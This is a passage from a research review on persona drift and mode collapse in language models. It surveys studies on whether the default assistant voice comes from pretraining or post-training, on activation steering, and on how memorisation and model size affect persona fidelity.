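In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reminder could counter drift in the opposite direction, away from the assistant's own manner. They took real coding sessions, the main one with 1,242 user turns, and asked models questions at different points. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model would typically deny having preferences after filler text of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session.

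On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.30 points away from the assistant's manner. The filler was as long as the session, so length alone cannot explain the shift. Across 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly, which is also evidence against gradual dilution. In later tests, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The size of the effect depends heavily on the grader, and the five models that graded the larger set of sessions disagreed even on its average direction.

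One reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model back close to the top of the scale. But the reminder states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which practically answers some of the test questions. On a separate test of following output formats, it worked no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder acts as a general reset, so its success is weak evidence about whether one short message could bring back Gaston.

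## Whether the default comes from pretraining or from later training

When a persona fades, a model usually returns to its default voice. Much of the evidence suggests that this voice comes from post-training, because base models write more varied text than the chat models built from them. Pretraining is another possible explanation, since developers train their models on similar collections of web pages, books and code, and the models might all pick up the same favourite phrases and ideas there.

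### Stories from successive versions of GPT-3

In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) had three OpenAI models write 4,374 short stories. Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing a few typical outputs and rarely produces others. The prompts varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story.

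All three models descended from GPT-3, and each had more post-training than the one before. The oldest had learned from example answers to follow instructions. The second had also learned from human ratings, and the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, had further training for conversation.

Hamilton then used a topic model to group stories with similar vocabulary. It found no coherent topic in most of the stories by the two older models, but many recurring topics in those by gpt-3.5-turbo, with keywords such as "kofi, tree, village, man". These topics appeared whatever author the prompt described. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred. Hamilton suspects that too much post-training had left gpt-3.5-turbo barely able to write as different authors.

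The study is now mainly of historical interest. It has no base model for comparison, and OpenAI published few details of how it trained these models, so they may have differed in other ways too. Stories without a coherent topic may also reflect incoherence rather than variety, which would make the older models look more varied than they were.

### Colours, animals and politicians

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports a larger comparison, of five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgements by people or another model about which answers are better.

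In the first task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each model simulated 150 people, who each answered twice. In one condition, the prompt began with a persona that had a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. In two control conditions, it began with text on an unrelated topic, either intact or with its words shuffled.

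For each word, Murthy and colleagues calculated

diversity = average over people of |distance within a person − distance between people| / √2

The first distance is between one person's two answers, and the second is between the answers of different people. If one person's answers are 5 units apart and different people's answers are 25 units apart, the score is 20/√2, or about 14. The score is 0 if different people's answers are no farther apart than one person's two answers.

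Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that. Preference training lowered the score by 0.495 on average, a statistically clear drop but a small one compared with the human score, so most of the gap probably existed before preference training. This doesn't show that pretraining caused the gap, because nearly all the models without preference training had already learned from example answers. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out.

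In the second task, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same word. For real people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most models it was far lower, and preference training lowered it by a further 0.079. The models generally disagreed no more about politicians than about animals.

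Murthy and colleagues found that irrelevant and shuffled text raised diversity more than either personas or a higher temperature. This partly reflects a weakness of the colour score. Both answers by one simulated person follow the same prompt, so any text that shifts the answers arbitrarily makes them vary more between simulated people than within one. The score doesn't measure whether simulated people differ in the way real people do. Even with this weakness, the personas contributed little, since they added less variety than shuffled words.

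### One model at every stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reduces the problem of the missing base model by following Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish the base model and a copy from each later stage. Each copy wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, without personas. The table gives semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

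| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 38% | 34% |

Both versions lost more diversity when trained on example answers than at any later stage. Two other language models wrote the examples for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the copy of Think that had already been trained on its examples, so the wider range of sources seems to have restored some of the lost diversity. The narrowing therefore depends on the training data as well as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that training on examples can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

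The models' outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The long conversations studied by Kong and colleagues showed the same pattern.

Base models make more mistakes, and mistakes vary, so some of the lost variety was worthless. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by repeating the measurement on correct answers only. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with less than 10% in one of the coding tests.

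Stories have no correct answer, but another model rated those by Think and Instruct above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Other models, trained from the base model with rewards alone, kept an average of 93% of its diversity. However, their stories were no better than the base model's, so they may have stayed varied partly because training had changed them less.

### How ratings can sharpen a pretrained preference

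Post-training may remove variety without determining which answer survives. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show mathematically how the two stages could combine. They start from the finding in psychology that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A base model's probability for a response is a rough measure of how familiar it is. If raters favour familiar text, the reward for response y to prompt x is

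r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a × log p₀(y | x)

where q is the response's true quality, p₀ is the base model's probability and a is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (The full version includes a noise term that makes no difference to the result.)

Preference training looks for a new distribution p that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − b × KL(p, p₀)

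The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and b sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the reward into this formula turns the familiarity term into p₀ raised to the power a/b, so that

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^g × exp(q(x, y) / b), where g = 1 + a/b

When raters favour familiar text, a is positive and g is above 1. Suppose that two metaphors for time are equally good, and that the base model compares time to a river with probability 0.6 and to a thief with probability 0.4. If g is 2, the probability of the river rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and that of the thief falls to 0.31. If g is 5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

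Post-training made the river dominant in this example only because it was already the most likely answer after pretraining. If the thief had been most likely, post-training would have made the thief dominant instead. Both stages therefore contribute to the default, since pretraining determines which answer is most likely and post-training makes that answer more likely still.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the more probable response tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated a, the strength of this tendency, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may well be more probable, so some of the effect may be a preference for quality.

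The size of the estimate is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used the log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means the average, the equivalent weight for a 100-token response is 0.0057 instead of 0.57. With b at 0.1, g would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it is strong.

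Ratings also cannot explain the largest loss of diversity, which came before preference training began. When the researchers had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 continue poems, semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. As with Olmo 3, most of the loss (about 70%) came from training on example answers, presumably because the model learned to imitate their shared style.

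### What sharpening would do to personas

The same formula applies when the prompt contains a persona, and it could produce two opposite failures. Suppose the base model agrees with a statement in 60% of its answers as a nurse and 40% of its answers as a banker. With g at 5, these become 88% and 12%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to more than 75, and each persona nearly always repeats its own most common answer. Suchecki and Florès found this pattern in GPT-5-mini.

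If instead 90% of the nurse's answers and 70% of the banker's agree, sharpening raises both above 98% and the difference almost disappears. The result would resemble Qwen3-4B's near-uniform answers to the moral dilemmas in Xiao and colleagues' study. Neither study tested whether sharpening was the cause. Doing so would require a comparison with base models.

### Asking for several answers

If post-training has made other answers improbable without removing them, a different prompt might recover them. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses along with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. With an ordinary prompt for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the examples were all about a woman called Elara who disappears. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses at work.

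With this prompt, the diversity of Tülu 3's poems after preference training was about 30%, which was two thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model.

The method also helped with personas. In one test, models played real participants in an experiment where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, with a persona matched to each participant. When the models proposed several replies at each turn and a program picked one, the simulated donations were closer to the real ones than when the models wrote a single reply. The personas were the same in both cases, so the ordinary prompt had left some of the variety within each persona unused.

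Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that requesting many answers without probabilities worked about as well. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

### The default voice inside a model

Another way to find the origin of the default voice is to look for it in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* describes how researchers did this in three chat models:

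1. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant. Five different prompts per role gave 1,200 answers for each.
2. Another model checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
4. They did the same for answers in the default voice.

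The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

axis = average activation in the default voice − average of the role vectors

The researchers also found the direction in which the roles differed most, without using the default voice. It closely resembled the axis in all three models. Bards and ghosts were near one end, and reviewers, consultants and the default voice were near the other.

To test what the axis does, the researchers used activation steering, adding a multiple of the axis to the model's activations while it was answering. They gave Qwen3-32B the role of an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the default voice, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering further in that direction often made the models sound mystical or theatrical, whatever their role. Steering towards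 the default voice made the models less likely to give harmful answers under personas designed to elicit such answers.

These results show that how fully a model adopts a persona depends partly on how strongly it tends towards its default voice. They are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations directly.

They then used the axis from chat models to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the researchers had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the default voice produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Something like the helpful assistant therefore already existed after pretraining, as a type of person in human text. In Gemma, the main directions along which roles differ were also nearly identical before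 and after post-training. That is weaker evidence, because the researchers measured the base model's activations on text that the chat model had written.

The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of a space of characters and "only loosely tethers" it there. That is encouraging for people who write persona prompts, but the axis measures how much a model sounds like an assistant, not how varied its ideas are. Two personas, such as a bard and a consultant, can be at opposite ends of the axis and still use the same metaphor, such as time as a river.

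### Selecting one character from many

The idea that the default voice belongs to one learned character is part of the persona selection model, a broader theory by Marks and colleagues. In this theory, a model learns characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and other AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer in that example.

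This theory explains why a model that developers trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states. The theory also explains why Claude writes about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, since most of the characters available to the model are human.

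The theory predicts that other characters remain available after post-training and that a prompt with enough evidence for one should bring it out. It also predicts that the default voice will resemble types of people in the pretraining data, as the Assistant Axis does in base models. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Chat models also contain some representations learned only in post-training, and current methods may be better at finding those inherited from pretraining.

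If post-training only selected one default character, it would still reduce variety, since one person's answers usually vary less than a crowd's. But a persona that fits many people should then restore the range of answers those people would give. GPT-5-mini's personas did not restore that range in Suchecki and Florès's survey, so selecting a default character is probably not the whole explanation. Sharpening may account for some of the rest.

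### Base models as mixtures of people

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put a similar idea into a formula. If u is the next message in conversation c, and z is the person who might be writing it, then

p(u | c) = sum over z of p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

The probability of a message is an average over everyone who might plausibly be speaking, weighted by how likely each speaker is. A base model trained on enough human text should come close to this average. Post-training concentrates the weight on one speaker, the assistant.

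Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Each model took the place of a human participant in real conversations, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and dialogues about booking or travel. They scored the messages with MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot logs, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower. The base models' messages were also more varied.

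In one example, a person planning a trip had ten preferences to share, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model just answered the greeting, while the chat model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. In this travel task, chat models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because Reddit threads and public chatbot logs may have been in their pretraining data. Post-training also didn't always make models match people less well. The post-trained Qwen2.5-14B matched the order in which people make requests and give information slightly better than its base model did.

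More importantly for persona prompts, none of the models received a description of a character. The base models had to infer the speaker from the conversation, while the post-trained models were told to simulate the user. So the experiment shows that base models are good at continuing a conversation as a plausible person, but not that they would follow an assigned persona better than post-trained models.

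Base models also sometimes wander off topic. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several candidate messages and a chat model pick the best one without changing it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety and matched the order of moves in human conversations most closely. A developer who wants varied characters could do the same, putting the persona in the chat model's instructions for choosing.

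### Making the system prompt stronger

If a chat model already responds to its persona, but too weakly, combining two models is unnecessary. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) amplify that response in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

Their method, contrastive decoding, computes the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the persona in the system prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then increases the difference between them. In terms of probabilities, the new distribution is

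p(token) ∝ p(token | persona)^(1 + s) / p(token | default)^s

where s is the strength. Suppose that an exact figure has a probability of 0.9 under the default prompt and 0.7 under the child persona, and that a vague answer has the remaining 0.1 and 0.3. Without amplification, the exact figure usually wins. With s at 1, its probability falls to 0.38, and with s at 2 it falls to 0.14.

Dong and colleagues had five models solve school mathematics problems as either a weak or a strong student. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

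| Model | Weak student, s = 0 | Weak student, s = 2 | Strong student, s = 0 | Strong student, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

With an ordinary prompt, the Qwen models solved nearly as many problems when told to play a weak student as when told to play a strong one. Olmo followed the instruction to be weak without any amplification, so not all chat models have difficulty playing a weak student.

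Amplification lowered every model's score when it played a weak student. It also lowered the scores for strong students by between 7.5 and 18 percentage points, so some of the new mistakes may come from general damage to the output. But the Qwen models' scores fell much more when they played weak students, which suggests that the persona was already influencing the output and the default had outweighed it. The method also worked for style. When Qwen-2.5-14B wrote as people of different ages, the average gap between the reading level of its text and the target fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8.

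Dong and colleagues did not compare the models' errors with those of real students, who make particular kinds of mistakes, so a low score does not show that a model imitates a weak student realistically. They also set the temperature to 0, so their results do not measure variety. The formula raises the persona's probabilities to a power above 1, much as sharpening does, and might make a persona both stronger and more repetitive.

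### Why a clean test is difficult

Base models follow persona instructions poorly, which makes it hard to test whether the default comes from pretraining or from later training. The test would be to give the same personas to a base model and to the chat model built from it. If the chat model's outputs stayed alike and the base model's didn't, post-training would be responsible.

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, assigned 12 models a high, neutral or low level of one personality trait and had them give interviews and write essays and social media posts. The base model Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 for matching its assigned level, and the chat version scored 0.65. With three levels, a model unaffected by its persona would score about 0.33. The base models also produced fewer valid outputs, as Murthy and colleagues found with Llama 2.

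*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) states that models learn to take on personas only in post-training. If so, post-training creates both the default voice and the ability to leave it. But *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) reports evidence that the characters come from pretraining. Its method, which removes parts of a network according to how active they are under a given persona, brought out a wealth-seeking persona almost as well in the base version of Llama 2 13B (66.0%) as in the chat version (70.5%). The base model may have the characters but not recognise a sentence such as "you are a retired nurse" as a request to play one.

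A direct comparison of base models and models with later training is hard to interpret, because varied answers from a base model could mean either that the answers fit the assigned personas or that they reflect none of them and have drifted off the task.

A fairer test would present the persona in a form that a base model naturally continues, such as the start of an interview with a retired nurse. The base and post-trained models would get the same text, with and without the persona, and researchers would compare only answers that stayed on task. They could then see whether post-training had reduced the persona's effect, the variety within each persona, or both. None of the studies here combined all of these steps.

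## Model size and memorised training text

Model size may also help explain why personas sometimes have so little effect. Larger models can reproduce more of their training text word for word, which is known as memorisation. A model that has memorised more text might draw on it more often and respond less to a persona. This would require memorised text to shape the model's ordinary writing strongly enough to outweigh the persona prompt. There is good evidence that larger models memorise more, but much less evidence that memorised text has this effect.

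### Recall from a matching opening

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out what has become a standard test for memorisation. They give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and have it continue by always picking the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorised if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

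"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested whether four GPT-Neo models could complete passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection of text they were all trained on. The models have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and each tenfold increase in size raised recall by 19 percentage points. Passages were easier to recover if they occurred more often in the Pile or if the prompt included a longer opening. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

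A good model can complete some passages without having seen them, such as a sequence of numbers. To check for this, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorisation.

The 19 points come from a sample that deliberately included a lot of repeated text. On that sample, going from the smallest model to the largest, which is 48 times the size, would add about 32 points. On randomly chosen passages of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model completed 4% and the largest 7%. Size therefore matters much less for ordinary passages than for passages repeated many times in the training data.

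Size is also a poor predictor of memorisation when the models come from different developers. OPT-66B reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, although OPT-66B is more than 500 times as large. OPT-66B's training data overlapped with the Pile but were not identical to it, and its developers had removed duplicates.

### Whole books and the limits of memory

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a similar test to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model would continue 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because 50 tokens in a row reach it only if each has a probability of about 87% on average.

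By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. It generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from only the first few words. But it had memorised less than 2% of most of the other books. Smaller models generally memorised less, though not for every book.

Models of about the same size differed widely in how much text they had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek haven't disclosed whether they trained on the same collection of books, so those models may have seen less of the text. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size.

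In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated the most that a model can store. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits of information about the sequences each model had kept. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for earlier estimates, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 in its set-up. The figure depends on the method, but in each case capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size.

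Even the higher estimates leave little room for exact wording. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit of storage for every 500 tokens. Such a model can memorise famous or often repeated passages, but not most of its training text.

When trained on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more data than this capacity could hold, they memorised less about each passage and learned more patterns that apply to many passages. A larger model trained on proportionally more data may therefore remember no more of an average passage than a smaller one.

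### Copying in ordinary writing

Users rarely start a prompt with the exact opening of a training passage. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) looked for copying in text that models generated without a prompt. They used the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile.

For each token in a text, they measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the training data, then averaged these lengths. If the training data were only "the cat sat on the mat", the lengths for the words of "my cat sat on a mat" would be 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, an average of about 1.2. The table gives some of the averages.

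| Text | Average longest match, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Human writing from after the Pile | 4.74 |
| Pythia 70M | 4.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.61 |
| Pythia 1B | 5.07 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 6.19 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 1.1 | 4.34 |

Larger models produced longer matches to their training text, but temperature mattered far more than size. Raising it slightly brought the largest model below the human average.

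A few long copies could also account for much of the size effect. The longest match for the 12B model was 376 tokens. One match of that length adds about 0.14 to the average over the 500,000 tokens in the sample, so about six of them would explain the whole gap between the 6.9B and 12B models. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard blocks of code, which have little to do with writing style. Long copies can't explain the whole effect, though, because shorter sequences were also less novel in the larger models.

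The effect of size mostly disappears when models have a task. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had OLMo and Pythia models finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with everyday objects. The table shows the share of six-token sequences in the output that did not occur in OLMo's training data. The Instruct model is the 7B model after post-training.

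| Task | Human answers | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64% | 63% | 62% | 68% |
| Poetry | 46% | 53% | 57% | 87% |
| Practical problem | 80% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

The larger base model copied slightly more than the smaller one in stories and slightly less in the other two tasks. Pythia 12B, which had the longest matches in Merrill and colleagues' experiment, was a little more original than Pythia 6.9B in all three tasks. The differences are small and each task had only 250 prompts, so they may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that larger models copy more when given a specific writing task.

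Searching for exact word matches misses paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead searched the full pretraining data of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for passages similar in meaning to the models' output. They divided each model's similarity score by the score for human writing, so a result of 1 means the model's output is as close to the training data as human writing is.

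Models that wrote without context stayed closer to their training data than models that continued 1,000 tokens of human text. With that context, the SmolLM models scored about 1 at both sizes tested, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A persona prompt also provides context, but it is usually much shorter, and Davydov and colleagues tested no personas.

In both studies, post-training made models copy less of their training text. Padmakumar and colleagues found this in only one pair of models, but Davydov and colleagues still found it when they counted only correct answers, so mistakes are unlikely to explain the drop in copying. This is a serious problem for the idea that memorised text produces the default voice. In Olmo 3, a later model from the same family as OLMo, post-training removed most of the variety in meaning. Models therefore seem to become more alike in what they write at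 the same stage of training that makes them copy less.

### Grammatical templates

A model can repeat a grammatical pattern without repeating the same words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled each word by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looked for recurring sequences of labels. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template, though the only word they share is "a".

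On average, 95% of the models' summaries of film reviews contained at least one of the most frequent six-word templates, compared with 38% of human texts. Settings that made word choice more random hardly changed this.

To find out where the templates came from, the researchers searched a sample of OLMo's pretraining data. About 75% of the model's templates were among the most common patterns there, compared with 34% of other sequences from its output. OLMo had learned the templates by the time its first copy was saved, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. This is good evidence that some habits of style come from pretraining and survive later training.

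Finding a model's templates in its training data is weak evidence of memorisation. Templates are by definition patterns that a model uses often, and any competent writer of English will often use patterns that are common in English. A stricter test gave OLMo the openings of passages that occur many times in its training data. OLMo reproduced the exact words in 5.3% of cases and the exact sequence of parts of speech in 6.4%, so counting memorised style as well as wording added only about one percentage point. In one of the extra cases, it changed "shy, redundant" to "timid, recursive" but otherwise kept most of the sentence.

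Template use also did not rise consistently with model size. In film reviews, Llama-2-70B used more than twice as many templates per word as Llama-2-7B, but the larger of two Alpaca models used fewer templates than the smaller one. In news articles, the two Llama models were almost equal.

### Famous phrases against instructions

The closest test of whether memorised text overrides a prompt comes from a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the winning entries, Memo Trap. Its 936 prompts instruct a model to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently, as if it had to finish "To be, or not to be, that is the" with a word other than "question".

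In most model families, larger models were more likely to give the famous ending. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. This result supports the argument from size more directly than any of the evidence on copying does.

But most of the models were base models, and all of them are now old. On several of the contest's tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered in the largest ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later tested reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Memo Trap. Longer reasoning made little difference, but the experiment did not compare models of different sizes. Memo Trap also puts the beginning of a famous phrase directly before the answer, where recall is strongest. A persona prompt such as "write about a bad day at work as a retired nurse" contains no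 such phrase.

Recalling training data and following the prompt also seem to be partly separate inside a model. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models to associate names with colours, such as Vicky with red, then gave them a short text that implied a different answer, such as crimson. By adjusting the neurons most closely linked to the choice, they switched GPT-2 from the memorised answer to the one the text implied in 83.7% of cases, and Llama 3.2 in 65.9%. The associations were artificial, but the result suggests that a model can have a fact in memory and still follow its prompt.

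### Identity drift in nine models

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that larger models are worse at keeping an identity. The researchers had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to make strangers feel close. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the agents filled in 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The questionnaires produce 40 scores in total, and the researchers counted how many did not change significantly during the conversation.

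| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B, 8x22B) | 27 | 19 | – |
| Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 20 | 16 | – |

The smallest model was the most stable in every family. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only 7 stable scores and GPT-4o had only 5, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. Llama 405B was no less stable than Llama 70B, so the pattern is less regular than the paper's summary suggests.

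None of the agents in this comparison were given a persona. The smaller models were stable partly because they often replied that they were an AI and explained the topic instead of talking about themselves. Larger models invented personal details, which became part of the conversation and may have influenced later answers. The experiment therefore shows that larger models were more likely to make up a character, but it doesn't test how well they keep one they have been given.

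The researchers tested assigned personas only on GPT-4o and Llama 405B, which they chose because both drifted a lot. Some personas were outgoing and goal-focused, and others were sensitive and easily influenced by a partner.

| Model | No persona | Outgoing persona | Sensitive persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 16 | 10 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results because its discussion swaps Llama's two persona scores. Choi and colleagues conclude that a persona may not help a model keep its identity. This fits the GPT-4o results, but Llama 405B had more than twice as many stable scores with an outgoing persona as with none.

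Even this improvement is uncertain. Choi and colleagues ran 20 conversations per model without personas but only 10 for each type of persona. A smaller sample makes a real change harder to detect, so a score is more likely to count as stable. They also did not measure memorisation, and they attribute the drift to larger models inventing more.

### Larger models with assigned personas

Studies that did assign personas to models of different sizes mostly contradict the argument. In the long dialogues described earlier, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost significantly less persona fidelity between the first round and the last, and that their personas interfered less with following general instructions. But even the largest models lost some fidelity, and recipes and travel plans still weakened their personas more than interviews did.

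This is better evidence than Choi and colleagues' comparison because the models had been assigned personas that they could fail to maintain. The analysis also accounted for differences between model families and personas when comparing model sizes.

In Xiao and colleagues' simulated population, fidelity also rose with model size, from 0.81 in Qwen3-4B to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B, but the larger model covered less of the human range. It also wrote less consistently in character. Differences between personas accounted for 34% of the stylistic variation in its self-introductions, compared with 51% for the smaller model. A larger model may therefore be better at stating its assigned traits but no better at expressing them in its prose.

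Kambhatla and colleagues report that personas add more lexical diversity in larger models. This would also count against the argument, but their conclusion is based mostly on DeepSeek-V3.

Two other studies measured the effect of personas on test scores. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Personas affected how well the models followed instructions at every size, but they affected reasoning less in the larger models. A persona usually shouldn't change the answer to a reasoning problem, so the smaller effect may be appropriate. *Principled Personas* (2025) concludes that size alone does not reliably make performance match a persona's attributes, such as education level, though larger models may adapt better when a persona suits the task.

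### Why more memory need not weaken a persona

Memorised text contains many voices. A model that has stored most of a Harry Potter book has stored the characters' speech as well as the narrator's. Storing more text does not in itself favour the voice of a helpful assistant over that of a wizard or a retired nurse. Post-training explains more easily than memorisation why every persona would drift towards the same default.

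Memorising an author's work might even help a model to write like that author. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on writers' complete works, expert readers came to prefer its imitations to those by skilled human writers. The training improved the imitations, but the researchers did not show that memorised passages were the cause. The model may instead have learned each author's general habits.

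Existing models of different sizes are also difficult to compare because their training data and post-training usually differ too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of *The Alchemist* than Qwen 2.5 72B, and in Choi and colleagues' experiment Llama had only 6 stable scores, compared with 16 for Qwen2 72B. This result is consistent with memorisation weakening a model's identity, but it could also be explained by the use of two different Qwen versions, the agents' lack of personas, or the different ways Meta and Alibaba post-trained their models.

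### The missing experiment

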